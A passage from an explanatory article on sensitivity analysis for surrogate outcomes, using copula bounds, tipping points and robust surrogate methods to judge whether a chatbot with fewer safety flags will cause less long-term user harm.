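The first two rows suggest that three drugs are very probably better than two, but the last leaves real doubt. The calculated effects approximately follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation d, so the resilience bound is m − 1.28d. The table implies that m is around 1 in every row, while d rises from about 0.45 to 0.6 and then 0.84. The most likely effect is therefore about the same in all three versions, which differ only in how much the researchers assumed the link might have changed.

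The same formula gives a quick check for a chatbot. Suppose an earlier change of model implies that B will cut harm by 2 points, and the company thinks drift in the link gives this estimate a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The chance that B increases harm is then about 9%. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the chance would be about 25%.

The method has two weaknesses for AI. It centres the bends on the old curves, so it allows for random drift but not for a reason to expect that B is worse than its score suggests. It also bends the two curves independently, so it counts changes that affect both models alike as a risk. If a hard winter made everyone lonelier, for example, harm would rise under both models and the effect would cancel out in the comparison.

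Assuming the wrong type of bend can lead an analysis to underestimate the possible harm. In one of Hsiao and colleagues' simulations, the data came from polynomial bends but the analysis used smooth random curves. The estimated probability of a paradox was 49%, close to the true 54%, but the estimated bound was −0.77 when the true bound was −3.32.

The company in the running example can't use this method yet, because it has no earlier study that followed users of two models for a year.

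### Restricting how closely flags and harm go together

In the running example, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds allow anything from 0 to 80 of every 1,000 users of A to be both flagged and harmed. The company can narrow this range by assuming a particular form of dependence and limiting its strength.

*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) links a person's outcomes under two treatments with a copula whose correlation lies in a stated interval. The same calculation works for flags and harm. It assumes that each user of A has a hidden tendency to draw unsafe replies and a hidden tendency to come to harm, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The 10% of users with the strongest tendency to draw unsafe replies are flagged, and the 8% with the strongest tendency to come to harm are harmed. Each value of r then determines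 the share of users who are both flagged and harmed. The last column assumes that A's harm rates for flagged and unflagged users carry over to B.

| Correlation r between the hidden tendencies | Ordinary correlation between flags and harm | Users of A both flagged and harmed, per 1,000 | Harm under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.10 | 0 | 8.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 18 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 28 | 6.9% |
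| 0.7 | 0.40 | 40 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 80 | 4.0% |

If the company can defend a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7, the range for harm under B narrows from 4.0–8.4% to 6.2–7.4%. The company must specify which correlation it means, because an expert who says "about 0.4" could mean either of the first two columns, and the results would differ by half a percentage point or more.

The direction of an association is often easier to defend than its strength. Chaoge and colleagues used data on births in Pennsylvania to estimate what percentage of healthy-weight babies born to non-smoking mothers would have had a low birth weight if their mothers had smoked. The unrestricted range was 6.3% to 14.3%. Assuming only that a baby's weights in the two situations are not negatively correlated narrowed it to 6.3% to 9.7%.

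Narrower assumptions are riskier. Chaoge and colleagues ran nine simulations that varied the form and strength of dependence, and compared three ranges for a similar quantity.

| Assumption about the correlation | Average width of the range | Simulations in which the range contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| Zero or positive | 0.25 | 8 of 9 |
| Narrow interval, standing in for expert knowledge | 0.07 | 0 of 9 |

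The researchers describe the results as fairly robust because the ranges changed little from one form of dependence to another. But the narrow range was wrong every time, even in the three simulations that used the correct copula. (The listed true values are the same for all three forms of dependence, although they should differ, so the comparison may itself contain an error.)

A copula chosen to fit ordinary cases can be badly wrong about extreme ones. Under a joint bell curve with any correlation below 1, extremes on the two measures become almost unrelated as they get rarer. Under other copulas, such as the Gumbel copula, they remain related, which statisticians call tail dependence.

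Suppose the company's records show 28 users per 1,000 who were both flagged and harmed. A bell-curve copula with r = 0.5 and a Gumbel copula with parameter 1.24 both match this figure. Under the bell-curve copula, about 5% of the 0.1% of users with the most alarming conversations are also among the 0.1% who suffer the most serious harm. Under the Gumbel copula, about 25% are. The company could not determine which copula is right from its records of ordinary flags and harms, but the difference matters a great deal if it hopes to prevent suicides by watching for alarming conversations.

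Iskandar analysed an example risk model in which the assumption about dependence noticeably changed the estimates of extreme outcomes. The unrestricted range is therefore safer for rare and severe harms than one based on a familiar copula.

### Guarding against a whole set of possibilities

In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for a way to use a surrogate that still works in the worst of a set of possible cases.

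For each person, let ΔS be the difference that a treatment makes to the surrogate and ΔY the difference that it makes to the outcome, where a higher Y is better. With one surrogate, the method predicts ΔY as b × ΔS for some number b. Compared with ignoring the surrogate, this reduces the average squared error by

2b × E[ΔS × ΔY] − b² × E[ΔS²]

Nobody can measure these averages directly, because they depend on how the same person would fare under both treatments. Liu and colleagues therefore define a set of plausible dependences and choose the b whose worst-case reduction across that set is largest. If ΔS and ΔY tend to have the same sign under some of these dependences and opposite signs under others, the best choice is b = 0, which means ignoring the surrogate. The method also adjusts for differences, such as in age, between the people who supplied the data and the people the prediction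 is about.

They tested it on kidney disease, using the change in kidney function over 18 months to predict the effect of a diet on the change over two years. They estimated b from each of three other trials and compared each prediction with the effect measured in the diet trial, which was 1.7 with a standard error of 0.7.

| Trial used to learn b | Patients | Usefulness of the surrogate in the worst case (0 to 1) | Prediction | Prediction if results under the two treatments are assumed independent |
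|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | 584 | 0.28 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

With ALTITUDE, the method stopped relying on the surrogate, while the usual assumption of independence produced a prediction more than twice the measured effect. With DAPA-CKD, assuming independence gave a slightly more accurate prediction than the method did. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where their method avoided the worst mistakes but was less accurate when independence was a good assumption.

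A prediction of zero means only that the surrogate gives no reliable information about the outcome. A drug regulator who sees zero will cautiously decline to credit the drug with a benefit, but a safety team would be making a mistake if it read zero as "no extra harm".

A "robust" verdict also depends on the method's assumption that people with the same characteristics respond in the same way in both studies. That is hard to believe of the kidney trials, because DAPA-CKD and ALTITUDE tested drugs, while the predictions concerned a diet.

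Liu and colleagues also point out that the ordinary surrogate paradox can still occur under their guarantee, which ensures only that ΔS × ΔY is positive on average. In the earlier example of gains and losses in different people, every user whose score rose suffered less harm and every user whose score fell suffered more, so ΔS × ΔY averaged 0.37. Average harm rose by 0.23 even though the average score improved.

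### A one-page report on model B

The company in the running example can assume both a restricted correlation and a cap on harm that bypasses the surrogate. The table shows year-long harm under B, which the company hopes is below A's 8%.

| Extra harm from B at the same score | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 points | 7.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| 1 point | 8.4% | 7.9% | 7.2% |
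| 2 points | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

At r = 0.3, the tipping point is only 0.6 points. In relative terms, B's benefit disappears if its users come to harm about 8% more often than A's users with the same score. At r = 0.7, the tipping point is 1.8 points, a relative increase of 29%.

An effect of 0.6 percentage points would be hard to rule out. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations in emotional health between people who had discussed emotional topics and those who had discussed politics. If harm means falling below some point on a bell curve of wellbeing, and B moved everyone down by that much, the share of users harmed would rise by about 0.9 percentage points. The trial compared conversation topics rather than models, so it shows only that effects of this size are realistic.

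A report to the people who decide on the release could fit on one page:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace A with B for all users |
| What we measured | Users with a flag after two weeks: 10% with A, 5% with B. Users harmed after a year with A: 8% |
| What we did not measure | Harm after a year with B, and how many of A's flagged users came to harm |
| Harm under B if A's harm rates carry over | 4.0–8.4% with no assumption about the correlation, 6.2–7.4% if it is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
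| Tipping point | B's benefit disappears if it adds 0.6 points of harm that the score misses (1.8 points at the higher correlation) |
| Our cap on such harm | 1 point in either direction, based on the size of effects in a four-week trial |
| Harm under B with this cap | 5.2–8.4% |
| Conclusion | B's better score does not establish that it will do less harm than A |
| What the ranges leave out | Sampling error, rare and severe harms, and harm that moves from one group of users to another |
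| What would help most | Matching some users' flags to their survey answers, and following users of both models for a year |

The company could still choose B. The same table shows that B is unlikely to be much worse on average, provided the cap is right, and the company may have other reasons to prefer it. But anyone who claims that B is safer in the long run would have to argue for a smaller cap or a higher correlation.

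### Who chooses the caps?

The main objection to these checks is that the answer depends on numbers somebody has to make up. A company that wants to release B could choose a cap of 0.5 points and announce that its result is robust. Someone analyzing the HIV trials could have done the same thing by choosing the type of bend after seeing the results.

The usual reply is that a forecast without a sensitivity check also relies on a made-up number. A company that reports harm under B as 6.2% has assumed a correlation of 0.7 and a cap of zero, without mentioning either. If it states the cap, critics can dispute that specific number. Reporting the tipping point is better still, because the company can calculate it without choosing a cap.

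This reply is partly convincing, but readers must still judge whether the tipping point, 0.6 points of extra harm, is likely. If nobody can judge that, the calculation only identifies what they disagree about. Readers of a tidy report may also forget the failures it leaves out, such as a judge that is less accurate for B. Companies could leave less room for abuse by setting their caps before they see B's scores and by having someone outside the product team choose the caps.

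### Evidence for setting a cap

The most direct evidence comes from the first people to use B for a long time. The company can compare their harm with that of A's users who had the same scores, and the difference is an estimate of the harm that bypasses the score. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for when researchers have the final outcome for only some participants. The method compares a benchmark estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy with estimates that rely on different sets of surrogates, then selects the one with the smallest estimated total error from bias and random noise.

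This works only if people with missing outcomes resemble people with known outcomes who had the same treatment, early measurements and background. Volunteers who tried B early may be unusual in other ways. The company would also need roughly 15,700 users of each model to measure the difference between them to within 0.6 points, given a harm rate of about 8%. With 1,000 users of each, the margin of error is 2.4 points, which is larger than the predicted benefit.

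Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of cases in which researchers have compared a surrogate index with the true long-run effect. Their job-training study shows what an entry could contain. The last column shows how people in the programme compared with others who had the same early record.

| Quarters of early data | Gain in employment predicted by the index | Extra gain that the early record missed |
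|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 5.2 points |
| 2 | 3.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 4.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 0.4 points |

Someone evaluating a similar programme could use the last column as a cap on the missed effect. After one or two quarters, a missed effect of that size in the wrong direction could cancel the predicted gain. After three quarters it could not, but the 95% confidence interval for the missed effect extends to 4.2 points, which equals the predicted gain, so a cautious evaluator would wait for the fourth quarter.

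The effect missed in Riverside was favourable, and one programme from the 1980s is weak evidence for setting a cap elsewhere. An AI company would need similar data on past model changes, each with a year of follow-up. Random audits of earlier releases would provide the data, and the largest gap in the data would be a sensible first cap.

**Expert estimates.** Until such records exist, companies will have to ask people who know the product and its users. In the simulations by Chaoge and colleagues, the narrow intervals failed every time, while the assumption of a zero or positive correlation nearly always held. These results suggest that companies should avoid asking for too much precision. Experts may do better with questions about direction, such as whether flagged users are more likely to come to harm than others. A company could also test its experts by asking them to predict the results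 of completed long-run studies they have not seen, then widen their intervals if too many results fall outside.
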